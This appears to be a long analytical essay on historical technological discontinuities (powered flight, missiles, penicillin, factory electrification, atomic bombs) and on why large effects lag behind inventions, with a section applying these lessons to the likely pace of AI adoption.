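AI Impacts also did not measure impact systematically. To find out whether jumps make abrupt impact more likely, we would need to know how often it follows jumps and how often it follows ordinary improvements. Case histories give us a few examples of each, and anyone looking for expensive failures will find some. The ten events that produced large, robust jumps also include the 1866 cable, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile, which hardly anyone would call unimportant. Grace's impression is that fame and jumps are connected,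 but not closely.

A record may also matter because faster progress follows it, even if the first machine is useless. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. With YBCO, for example, progress in superconducting temperature rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is confirmed, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress on the same metric, though few users may care about that metric.

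## How did powered flight get from 1903 to a paying industry?

The Wright Flyer made the first controlled, sustained flight by a powered machine heavier than air. It had no practical use, so nobody had a reason to buy one, but it led to fast progress. On 17 December 1903 it took off from a rail at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, and flew 120 feet in 12 seconds. The longest of the four flights that day covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, according to the National Air and Space Museum's *Milestones of Flight*. The Flyer was heading into a strong wind, so a good runner could have kept up.

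In October 1905 Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles in 39 minutes, about 150 times as far as the best flight at Kitty Hawk in 1903. *The Wright Brothers built this plane—and changed the world forever* (Lancaster, 2026) dates the first truly practical aeroplane to this stage. The plane still had no buyer, since the US Army had turned down the brothers' first approaches. The Army did not publish its requirements for a flying machine until December 1907, according to *The Army's Specification No. 486* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

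According to Bradsher (2019), *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*, the Army's 1908 contract required a machine that could carry two people and enough fuel for 125 miles, stay up for an hour, fly at 36 miles an hour and land in a condition to take off again. The price was $25,000, plus $2,500 for each mile an hour above 40. A crash in September 1908 killed the passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, and delayed the trials until the next summer. The Wrights then passed the trials and earned a $5,000 bonus. But the Army owned no other aeroplane for nearly two years, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wright 1909 Military Flyer*.

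The first scheduled airline using aeroplanes opened on 1 January 1914, between St. Petersburg and Tampa in Florida. The flight across the bay cost five dollars and took 22 minutes, hours less than the boat or train. Transportation History's *1914* counts 1,205 passengers by the last flight on 5 May, when the tourist season ended. Provenzo's *St. Petersburg-Tampa Airboat Line* (1979) gives the closing date as 31 March. The passenger count may be too high, since Transportation History also gives a total of 172 flights and the flying boat normally had room for only one passenger. The line was popular, but carrying people one at a time brought in little money. Even 1,205 full fares would have come to about $6,000, a fifth of what the Army had paid for one aeroplane.

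### War creates a market

Armies had meanwhile found that even a slow, fragile aeroplane worked well for observing behind the enemy's lines. *Three-dimensional Warfare* (House, 2019) reports that both sides in the French army's 1910 manoeuvres used aircraft for reconnaissance and to direct artillery. When war began in 1914, France had about 141 aeroplanes and Germany about 295, and Britain sent roughly fifty to France, according to 1914-1918-online.

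Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Influence of Airpower on the Marne* argues that a handful of these early machines may have influenced the outcome of the war more than the thousands flying in 1918. Their crews' reports, including one of a gap in the German line, helped the Allies stop the German advance on Paris in September 1914. The argument is plausible, even though the magazine belongs to an association that promotes air power and French commanders had other sources of information, such as intercepted radio messages. The value of a scouting report depends on the decision it informs, and an aircraft that met the US Army's 1908 requirements could have brought back such a report.

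Production then grew enormously. France built about 68,000 aircraft during the war and had 4,500 in the field at the end, according to *The War in the Air*. The main powers built about 220,000 in total, according to national figures from a printed encyclopedia that a forum user quotes in *WOFF development update 9 April 2020*. *The War in the Air* puts French battle losses at 52,000. Another forum user doubts that enemy action caused all of these losses, because late in the war the French wrote off aircraft whenever something better was available.

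Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the Wright Flyer had little effect on things people cared about, and that few people had been working on flight beforehand. He seems right about the machine of 1903. Fifteen years later, though, aircraft were being built by the hundred thousand and no major army would fight without them. In between came better engines, longer range, guns, bombs, trained crews and governments willing to pay almost any price. Anyone who judged flight by its effects in 1910 would have badly underestimated it, though it would also have been wrong to expect Kitty Hawk to change warfare by 1905.

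The wartime market did not last. Governments cancelled their orders after the armistice, and civilian customers did not need tens of thousands of aircraft.

### Mail pays for the airlines

Mail suited the aircraft of the 1920s better than passengers did. It was light and unaffected by noise or cold, and delivering a cheque or contract a day sooner could be worth a good deal to a bank or business. The US Post Office began an air mail service in 1918, and in 1925 Congress allowed it to hire private companies to carry the mail. These contracts supported most of the early American airlines, many of which carried passengers mainly as an extra.

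From 1930 the Post Office paid airlines for space on an aircraft instead of the weight of the mail, which encouraged them to buy larger aircraft with room for passengers. In 1934 President Roosevelt cancelled the contracts after accusations that officials had shared them out unfairly. New contracts followed within months, generally at lower rates, so airlines had more reason to want an aircraft that could cover its costs from fares.

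That summer, American Airlines asked Douglas for a plane as roomy as its slow Curtiss Condors, which had sleeping berths, but as fast as the new DC-2. Douglas first planned to reuse 85 per cent of the DC-2's parts but reused only 15 per cent, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The resulting DC-3 had a wider body, longer wings and more powerful engines. Its main features, such as all-metal construction and retractable landing gear, had already appeared on other recent airliners.

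A made-up example shows how such changes can turn a loss into a profit. Suppose an airliner with 14 seats, as in the DC-2, costs 60 cents a mile to fly. If the airline sells 70 per cent of the seats at 5.7 cents a mile, the average fare in 1935, it takes in 56 cents a mile and loses 4. Now suppose a larger version has 21 seats, as in the usual daytime DC-3, and costs a tenth more per mile to fly. With the same share of seats sold, the airline takes in 84 cents a mile, spends 66 and makes a profit of 18.

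The DC-3 is "widely considered" the first airliner that could make such a profit, according to F. Robert van der Linden, a curator quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *How the DC-3 Revolutionized Air Travel*. Airlines still took government help, including mail money. American Airlines also borrowed $4.5 million from a federal agency, enough to buy more than fifty DC-3s at the original price of $79,500 each.

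Powered flight had to cross two thresholds to become a paying industry. The first was controlled flight, which the Wrights achieved in a single morning, though it made little difference to anyone else for years. The second was profit without subsidy, which engineers approached through many small gains in speed, size and running costs. Once the DC-3 reached it, airlines switched quickly, because most of them needed a plane only slightly better than the DC-2.

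Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the Wrights in a 2021 debate about how suddenly AI might change the world. Yudkowsky treated their flight as something that happened one day without a trend leading up to it. Cotra, explaining Christiano's view, replied that we should expect smooth progress in things many people are trying hard to improve, such as cost per mile travelled, and not in "height flown". The history of airliners mostly fits Cotra's description, although the aircraft that airlines flew changed less smoothly than costs fell.

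### How much of the growth was due to the DC-3?

The DC-3 can't explain all of the fivefold rise in US passenger-miles from 1935 to 1941, because part of that rise came before the aircraft entered service in the second half of 1936. If the fivefold figure is comparable with Barger's 3.7-fold rise from 1936 to 1941, traffic grew by more than a third between 1935 and 1936.

Some of the remaining growth came from recovery from the Depression. US output, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 40 per cent between 1936 and 1941. If air travel had grown in proportion to output, recovery would account for a factor of 1.4 and leave 2.6 for everything else. But flying was a luxury, so it may have grown faster than output. If each extra 1 per cent of output brought 2 per cent more air travel, recovery would account for a factor of about 2 and leave 1.9.

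However, economic recovery cannot fully explain the growth of air travel in the 1930s. Traffic had grown just as fast from 1930 to 1935, although economic output was slightly lower in 1935 than in 1930. Growth was easier then because so few people flew. Keeping up the same pace from a much larger base probably required better aircraft.

Regulation is a weaker explanation. The Civil Aeronautics Act gave a federal agency control over fares and routes in 1938, when airlines had nearly finished switching to the DC-3. It may have helped afterwards by stabilizing the industry, or held traffic back by protecting existing airlines from new competitors. The earlier changes in mail contracts probably mattered more, because they affected which aircraft airlines wanted to buy.

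The effect of airports is harder to separate from that of the DC-3. New Deal relief programmes built or improved hundreds of airports in the 1930s, and these would have been useful to any airliner. But a fast airliner was more valuable when it had more places to land, and airports also gained value from the additional flights. Multiplying the two effects as if they were independent would therefore give the wrong answer.

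Lower fares explain little of the industry's growth. Smithsonian magazine reports that fares fell from 5.7 cents a mile in 1935 to what must be about 5 cents in 1940 (it prints ".05 cents"), or roughly 12 per cent. But passengers got a faster trip with fewer stops for their money. Flying from New York to Los Angeles took almost 26 hours in 1934, with as many as 15 stops and at least two changes of plane. By 1937 it took 17 and a half hours, usually on a single plane with three fuel stops.

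A reasonable guess is that the DC-3 and the changes that came with it, including better airports and schedules, roughly doubled traffic over five years compared with what recovery alone would have produced. This mattered a lot to the airlines but had little effect on how Americans travelled. Just over two million flew in 1940, in a country of 132 million, and a coast-to-coast return ticket cost $300.

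The Second World War then made air travel cheaper to provide. Douglas built more than 10,000 aircraft of the DC-3 family, most of them for the military, and airlines bought many of the surplus ones after the war. So much of the post-war growth also depended on aircraft that a government had paid for.

### The range threshold

The first non-stop Atlantic crossing by aeroplane, in June 1919, depended on a threshold in range. The record for crossing the ocean follows a simple rule:

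transatlantic speed record = highest speed of any craft with enough range to cross

For aeroplanes, enough range meant about 1,600 miles.

The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour (26 knots), close to the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots when they flew across the Atlantic in 1919. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts their jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

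Suppose, as a simplification, that aircraft speed rose evenly from 26 to 106 knots over those sixteen years, or by 5 knots a year, while liners stayed at 26. If aircraft had reached the necessary range in 1911, the record would have jumped by 40 knots. Because they reached it in 1919, the record jumped by 80. The jump grew with each year that aircraft lacked the range, even though their speed rose steadily.

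The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, had offered a large cash prize for the crossing, so the flight was worth paying for as a feat, but it was poor transport. AI Impacts notes that the crew took the shortest reasonable route in a modified bomber, gave up other useful features for range and crash-landed in Ireland. Apart from airships and a brief flying-boat service in 1939, ocean liners kept the passenger trade until after the Second World War. The first post-war airliners took 16 or 17 hours, about as long as Alcock and Brown had taken over a much shorter route. Jets cut this to seven hours in 1958, and aircraft carried more passengers than liners by the 1960s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833*. That was some forty years after the jump in speed.

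Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the R-7. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the R-7 flew at around 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. The speed is uncertain, but AI Impacts is confident that the jump was at least a hundred years, because a slow ballistic missile could not have crossed the ocean.

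An aeroplane can fly slowly for a long way if it carries enough fuel. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest distance it can cover is

range = speed² ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To avoid a jump of a hundred years, the R-7 would have had to travel horizontally at less than 2,314 knots. At that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. By the same simplified physics, even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots.

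Grace points out that someone watching rockets in the 1950s could have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and the formula gives the speed a rocket needs to cross an ocean. The record for crossing the Atlantic would not have helped them predict it, since no rocket appeared in it until one could make the whole trip.

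## Why does it take so long to get from an invention to a large effect?

Airlines had no aircraft that could make a profit from passengers alone until more than thirty years after Kitty Hawk, and engineers spent much of that time improving the aircraft. Even after an invention works, its effects can be delayed for decades because nobody can make enough of it or because its users lack other things they need to profit from it. Penicillin stayed scarce for about fifteen years after its discovery, and electric motors were on sale for decades before most factories had a layout that made good use of them.

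### Making enough penicillin

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a stray mould had killed the bacteria around it in a dish. He called the active substance penicillin. It broke down easily, and neither Fleming's assistants nor the chemists who tried later could purify it, so for ten years doctors had no drug to test.

A group at Oxford led by Howard Florey and Ernst Chain eventually extracted penicillin as a fairly stable powder. In May 1940 they infected eight mice with a deadly dose of streptococcus bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning the untreated mice were dead and the treated ones were alive. In February 1941 the group treated Albert Alexander, a 43-year-old policeman with a severe infection. He improved for several days, but the penicillin ran out, even though the team recovered some from his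 urine and used it again, and he died in March.

The mould needs air, so the Oxford group grew it as a mat on top of shallow liquid, in bedpans and other flat vessels. To double the amount of penicillin, they had to double the number of vessels, and treating one case of blood poisoning took about 2,000 litres of liquid. That summer Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States to look for manufacturers.

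At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, researchers fed the penicillin mould corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, and raised the yield about tenfold. In 1943 they found a more productive strain on a melon from a local market, and other laboratories irradiated its descendants to get even more productive ones. Engineers also learned to grow the mould throughout a deep tank by stirring the liquid and pumping in sterile air, so output depended on the tank's volume rather than its surface area. In March 1944 Pfizer opened a plant in Brooklyn with 14 tanks of 7,500 gallons each.

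The first American patient treated with penicillin, in March 1942, used half the country's supply, and by June there was enough for about ten people, according to AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020). The table below shows how US output then grew. Its last column assumes 1.2 million units per patient, the dose in the first syphilis trial in 1943, though some doctors later used four times as much.

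| Year | US output, billion units | Syphilis patients this could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 17,500 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.4 million |
| 1945 | about 6,800 | 5.7 million |

Penicillin output rose about eightyfold in one year and fourfold in the next. By 1949 the price of 100,000 units had fallen from 20 dollars to less than ten cents. Scaling up took about four years from the first patient, compared with the twelve years between Fleming's discovery and the Oxford experiments on mice. The war probably sped it up, because the US government paid for some of the plants and gave tax relief on others, and the armed forces wanted all the penicillin that firms could make. A company that had to find its own customers would have had good reason to build one plant and see how it did before building more.

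### Why syphilis deaths did not jump

Even this increase in supply did not produce a jump in syphilis figures. US cases fell by about 80 per cent over fifteen years, but AI Impacts finds that the largest change, in 1944, equalled only four years of progress at the earlier rate. The case figures begin in 1941, so that rate is based on three years of data. The steepest fall in deaths equalled only five years of progress, and it began slightly too early for penicillin to explain it. The only other cause the researchers could identify was a national campaign of education, blood tests and clinics, which the US Surgeon General started in 1938.

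The older treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90 per cent of the patients who completed it. But it took about a year of injections, and perhaps only a quarter of patients had enough of them. Penicillin took about eight days. In rough terms:

share of patients cured = share who complete treatment × cure rate among those who do

For arsenic and bismuth this gives 0.25 × 0.9, or about 23 per cent. If nearly everyone completed the penicillin treatment and 85 per cent of them were cured, the share cured was almost four times as high. Some American results after May 1944 were worse, at about 60 per cent, but that would still be more than two and a half times the share for arsenic and bismuth. AI Impacts did not check whether the old and new studies defined a cure in the same way.

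A fourfold gain in cures should have some effect, but it would appear slowly in the number of deaths because syphilis usually kills many years after infection. A patient cured in 1945 might otherwise have died in the 1960s. Penicillin also treats other infections. A wounded soldier with an infected leg had no equally good older drug, so a similar study of wound infections might well find a sharper change.

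### Factories built for steam

Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). In most factories of the time, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long steel shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If it broke, work stopped in the whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work.

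The first factories to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s, some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. A few put a motor on every machine, which is called unit drive and let them remove the shafts.

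Energy savings gave manufacturers little reason to make these changes. Fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of a product's cost, so group drive, which typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal, reduced that cost by less than 1 per cent. Unit drive was valuable because it let manufacturers arrange machines in the order of the work. Materials travelled shorter distances, cranes could move freely overhead, and one department could change its layout while the rest kept running. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports probably came from the more successful firms, since those with disappointing results had less reason to describe them at engineering meetings.

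Most engineers thought by 1904 that unit drive would eventually take over for nearly all large tools. Yet group drive still had defenders in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked well enough. An owner should replace a working factory only if

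running cost of the old factory > running cost of the new one + cost of building it

Suppose an old steam factory makes a product for 90 dollars per unit in running costs. A new electric factory would make it for 75 dollars, plus 20 dollars per unit to pay for the building and machines. That totals 95 dollars, so the owner keeps the old factory. Someone with an empty plot has to pay for a building and machines in any case. If these would also add 20 dollars per unit for a new steam factory, its total would be 110 dollars, so they would build the electric one. Much of the old stock of buildings and machines therefore has to wear out before the average factory changes.

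Motors spread long before productivity rose. The table combines Devine's figures with David and Wright's estimate of the electric share in 1919.

| Decade | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | under 5% to 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 25% to just over 50% | +12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | just over 50% to 78% | +72% | +52% |

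By 1919 electricity supplied half of the power in American factories, but the effect was barely visible in their productivity. Over the next ten years, factories increased output by 64 per cent while using slightly fewer hours of work. A forecaster who looked only at the spread of electric motors would have expected this gain about ten years too early.

The boom of the 1920s had other causes too. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and new laws then kept immigration low. After 1920, industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to save labour and to keep experienced workers. Power from large regional utilities had also become cheaper, and Henry Ford was openly promoting his assembly line. David and Wright find that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. This suggests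 a widespread cause, but high wages and cheap power were both about as widespread as electrification. Better evidence that the motors contributed is that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more. Even so, nobody can say with much confidence how large the boom would have been without the change in wages.

### Investment that the accounts miss

Some of the delay may also come from the way statisticians measure productivity. National accounts record a firm's purchase of a machine as an investment, but when the firm spends a year redesigning its work and retraining its staff, they mostly record the wages without counting what that effort produced. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that this makes productivity growth look too low in the early years of a major technology and too high later.

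Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the process while the other 90 make 90 units a year. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the redesign is valuable. Then all 100 return to production and make 112 units a year, which puts measured productivity 12 per cent above where it started. But the firm gave up 20 units of output for the redesign. If an investment of that size normally has to earn a fifth of its value each year, four of the extra 12 units are the return on it, and the real gain in productivity is about 8 per cent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

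For a whole economy, the error is approximately

true growth − measured growth = (hidden investment as a share of output × its growth rate) − (income share of hidden capital × its growth rate)

When a technology is new, firms increase their hidden investment quickly but have built up little hidden capital, so the first term is larger. Later, the investment levels off while the capital keeps adding to output, and the sign can change.

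Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, counting the hidden investment that goes with computer hardware and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figures. They infer this investment largely from firms' share prices, which may also reflect market power or optimism. If the estimate is about right, computers had raised productivity a good deal more by 2017 than the statistics showed. That would not mean the change was quick, because firms still had to do the redesigning and retraining.

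### How long countries wait

Penicillin and electric motors are only two cases, and historians may remember them because their stories are neat. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies in transport, communications, computing, health care, steel and electricity. On average, a country adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, or 45 years in the version published in 2010. The delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years in the 2008 version. Differences between technologies explained 54 per cent of the variance, and differences between countries explained 18 per cent.

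The lags shortened throughout the two centuries that the data cover, so the trend began well before computers. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later, according to an extract from the paper in Foresight Institute's *More on the “is technological change accelerating” front*. Projecting this forward would be unwise, because at that rate the average lag of 47 years would fall to zero for a technology invented about 110 years after the typical one in the sample. Recent technologies also seem to arrive faster than they do if researchers can include only those that have already spread.

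These lags measure when a country starts to use a technology, not when the technology starts to matter there. A country with one telephone exchange in its capital has adopted the telephone, even if most of its people still cannot use one. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) therefore separates arrival from intensity of use. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average lag in arrival was 42 years. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrives, but have fallen further behind in how much they use it.

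### Will AI wait as long?

AI software reaches users almost immediately. A company can offer a new model in most of the world on the day of its release, and customers do not have to scrap a factory to use it. The need to build data centres and power stations limits supply, but a better model can often run on the same chips as the last one. If AI's effects are delayed, it will mostly be because of the time it takes to get approvals, obtain data and reorganise.

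Science is a good place to look for such delays because scientists took up AI early. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half used it every day. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

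A simple formula explains how scientists can save so much time without making discoveries much faster. If AI speeds up part of a project by some factor, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (share of time not affected + share affected ÷ factor)

Suppose a project spends half its time on desk work (reading, coding and writing) and half in the laboratory. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month but its scientists now produce twenty, the backlog grows by ten a month and the number of results stays the same. The results may be better, though, because the scientists can pick the ten most promising ideas to test.

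AI also creates some new work. Among scientists who save time with it, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction of what a protein does, a biologist must make the protein and test it. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford whom Hall interviewed, says that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be very expensive.

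These survey answers are scientists' own impressions, and the survey may include too many keen users of AI because it recruited through online panels. Google, which employs many of the researchers, also sells AI, but that gives it little reason to exaggerate the bottlenecks. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders, and adds that datasets and peer review will have to change. OpenAI's data are consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Of those who answered their survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they were already ChatGPT users, and the speed-up they expected could be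 modest.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, their adoption, and the slow changes in organisations and laws that follow. They expect this process to take decades, as it did with electricity. They argue that caution limits the speed of adoption in areas where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They also point out that counts of users can overstate how much people use AI. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

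*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that doctors, lawyers and programmers were already using chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. The group also expects AI to have its first very large effect on AI research, inside a few companies that don't need permission from outside customers. Capabilities could then rise far above today's level while most of the economy is still adapting to older systems.

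Later in 2025, members of both camps wrote a joint article and found that they agreed on more than their titles suggest. Both expected AI to behave much like other technologies until it could do nearly everything people can do. Both also thought that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived and went into use soon. They disagree mainly about how soon it will come, which we cannot work out from the history of electric motors.

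Old factories slowed electrification because they lasted a long time and were expensive to replace. Office routines also last a long time, but a new company can start without them, much as a manufacturer building on an empty plot could give each machine its own electric motor from the start. AI may also do some of the work needed to adopt it, such as writing the software that connects it to a firm's records or training the staff. These seem good reasons to expect delays shorter than electrification's forty years in work that people do entirely on computers, but they are much weaker reasons where the slow step happens in a patient's body.

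In January 2020 the American company Moderna settled the design of its covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The US government helped pay for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, much as it had with penicillin, and regulators authorised it in December after a trial with about 30,000 people. New vaccines had usually taken many years, so governments can shorten the slow steps when they want to. Those steps still took eleven months, however, and a perfect AI designer would have saved only the two days spent on design.

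## Did the first atomic bombs change war as sharply as they changed explosive power?

The atomic bomb had almost none of the delay that held back electric motors. The United States tested the first one on 16 July 1945 and destroyed most of Hiroshima with another three weeks later. Nearly everything else the bomb needed already existed, including a bomber that could carry it, trained crews and airfields within range of Japan.

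Explosives are usually rated by the weight of TNT that would release as much energy as one kilogram of the explosive. The strongest chemical explosives of the time rated about 2. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and released as much energy as 21,000 tonnes of TNT, so it rated about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, assuming that progress before 1945 was exponential. Assuming linear progress still gives more than 3,000 years, so the jump is thousands of years either way.

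How much war changed depends on whether we look at the destruction of cities, the Japanese surrender or the plans that governments made afterwards.

### Destroying a city

American bombers had been burning Japanese cities for five months before Hiroshima. The table compares the two atomic attacks with the deadliest fire raid, using American figures from just after the war.

| | Tokyo, 9–10 March | Hiroshima, 6 August | Nagasaki, 9 August |
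|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that dropped bombs | 279 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of bombs | 1,667 tons | about 5 tons | about 5 tons |
| Area destroyed, square miles | 15.8 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Dead or missing | about 84,000 | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 |

Later estimates are higher for all three cities, at around 100,000 deaths in Tokyo and, by the end of 1945, about 140,000 in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki.

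The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, estimated that doing the same harm with ordinary bombs would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons at Hiroshima and 125 carrying 1,200 tons at Nagasaki. By weight, the atomic bombs were roughly 430 and 230 times as destructive as ordinary ones. Those gains are huge, but they are only about a tenth of the gain in energy at Hiroshima and a twentieth at Nagasaki.

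Much of the energy went to waste because a blast spreads in three dimensions and a city is nearly flat. The distance at which a blast can knock down a house grows with the cube root of its energy, so

area destroyed ∝ number of bombs × (energy of each bomb)^(2/3)

By this rule, a 16,000-ton explosion flattens about as much ground as 635 separate one-ton explosions. Fire caused much of the damage in all three cities, so the rule is only a rough guide.

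Wilson (2007), in *The Winning Weapon?*, argues that Japan's leaders might not have seen much difference between Hiroshima and the other raids. A typical raid of 500 bombers could drop 4 or 5 kilotons of bombs, and the Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to 16. In the three weeks before Hiroshima, American aircraft attacked 25 cities. Eight of them were damaged more than Hiroshima, though none lost as many people. American bombers were hitting a city every other day on average. The United States expected to have about seven more atomic bombs by November, about one every twelve days. At first, they would have added little to the rate at which it could destroy cities.

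The change in what a single aircraft could do was much sharper, and it would have mattered more against an enemy with good air defences. Suppose a defender shoots down a tenth of the bombers on every raid. A force of 220 bombers with conventional bombs, destroying one city per raid, would lose 22 aircraft on the first raid and more than half the force after seven. If each of the 220 carried an atomic bomb, 198 would get through on the first raid. However, Japan's defences were weak by August 1945, and the United States did not own 220 atomic bombs until 1950.

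The first atomic bombs were also an expensive way to make an explosion. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, notes that energy per dollar may be a better measure of progress than energy per kilogram if the aim is to blow things up cheaply. AI Impacts estimates that one more bomb in 1946 cost $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, over the first nine bombs raises the figure to $111,000. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920.

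AI Impacts calls this evidence weak. The price of an extra atomic bomb comes from what the pilot told an admiral just before take-off for Nagasaki, and the price of TNT leaves out the other parts of an ordinary bomb. Still, the figures allow a rough comparison. Destroying Hiroshima with 2,100 tons of ordinary explosive would have cost $22 million at the price of TNT, while another atomic bomb cost about $335 million. The difference would have bought nearly forty new B-29s, and the Tokyo raid lost 14. Even with fuel and wages for 220 crews, firebombing was probably the cheaper way to destroy a Japanese city in 1945. Nuclear weapons became cheaper for their explosive power later. A 2013 American plan for some 3,000 weapons works out at about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent.

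### The surrender of Japan

Japan announced its surrender nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union also entered the war against Japan in that time, so the timing alone doesn't show that the bomb had an abrupt effect.

| August 1945 | Events |
|---|---|
| 6 | An American bomber destroys most of Hiroshima. |
| 7 | President Truman's announcement of an atomic bomb reaches Tokyo. The Japanese cabinet meets and decides to investigate. |
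| 8 | Emperor Hirohito tells the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, to end the war as soon as possible. That evening in Moscow the Soviet Union declares war. |
| 9 | Soviet troops invade Manchuria, which Japan controls. Japan's Supreme Council meets at 10.30 a.m. and hears of the Nagasaki bomb during the meeting. It splits over what terms to accept. |
| 10 | Soon after 2 a.m. the emperor decides to surrender if the throne keeps its powers. |
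| 12 | The American reply, which puts the emperor under an Allied commander, reaches Tokyo. |
| 14 | The emperor overrules the army again and accepts. Some officers attempt a coup overnight. |
| 15 | The emperor announces the surrender on the radio. |

The historians Richard Frank and Sadao Asada attribute Japan's surrender mainly to the bomb. Frank explains in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War* that Japan's leaders had relied entirely on a plan to kill so many American invaders that the United States would offer better terms. The plan could not work if the Americans had no need to land. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki said in December 1945 that the council had planned for a decisive battle on the beaches until its members concluded, because of the bomb, that no landing would come.

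Frank's case also rests on how firmly Japan's leaders had refused to surrender before Hiroshima. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009), none of the eight men who controlled Japan's policy had proposed any surrender terms. In July the ambassador in Moscow told Togo that the best Japan could hope for was unconditional surrender with the throne preserved, and Togo rejected even that. The Soviet attack didn't change the generals' minds either. Yoshijiro Umezu, the army chief of staff, called the attack unfavourable but thought the plan for a last battle could still work.

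The emperor had to overrule the generals, so explaining the surrender depends largely on what moved him. In *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, an exchange of letters, Asada argues that the shock of Hiroshima did. He relies mainly on the records of Togo and of Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser. The emperor's radio speech also mentioned the new bomb but not the Soviet Union.

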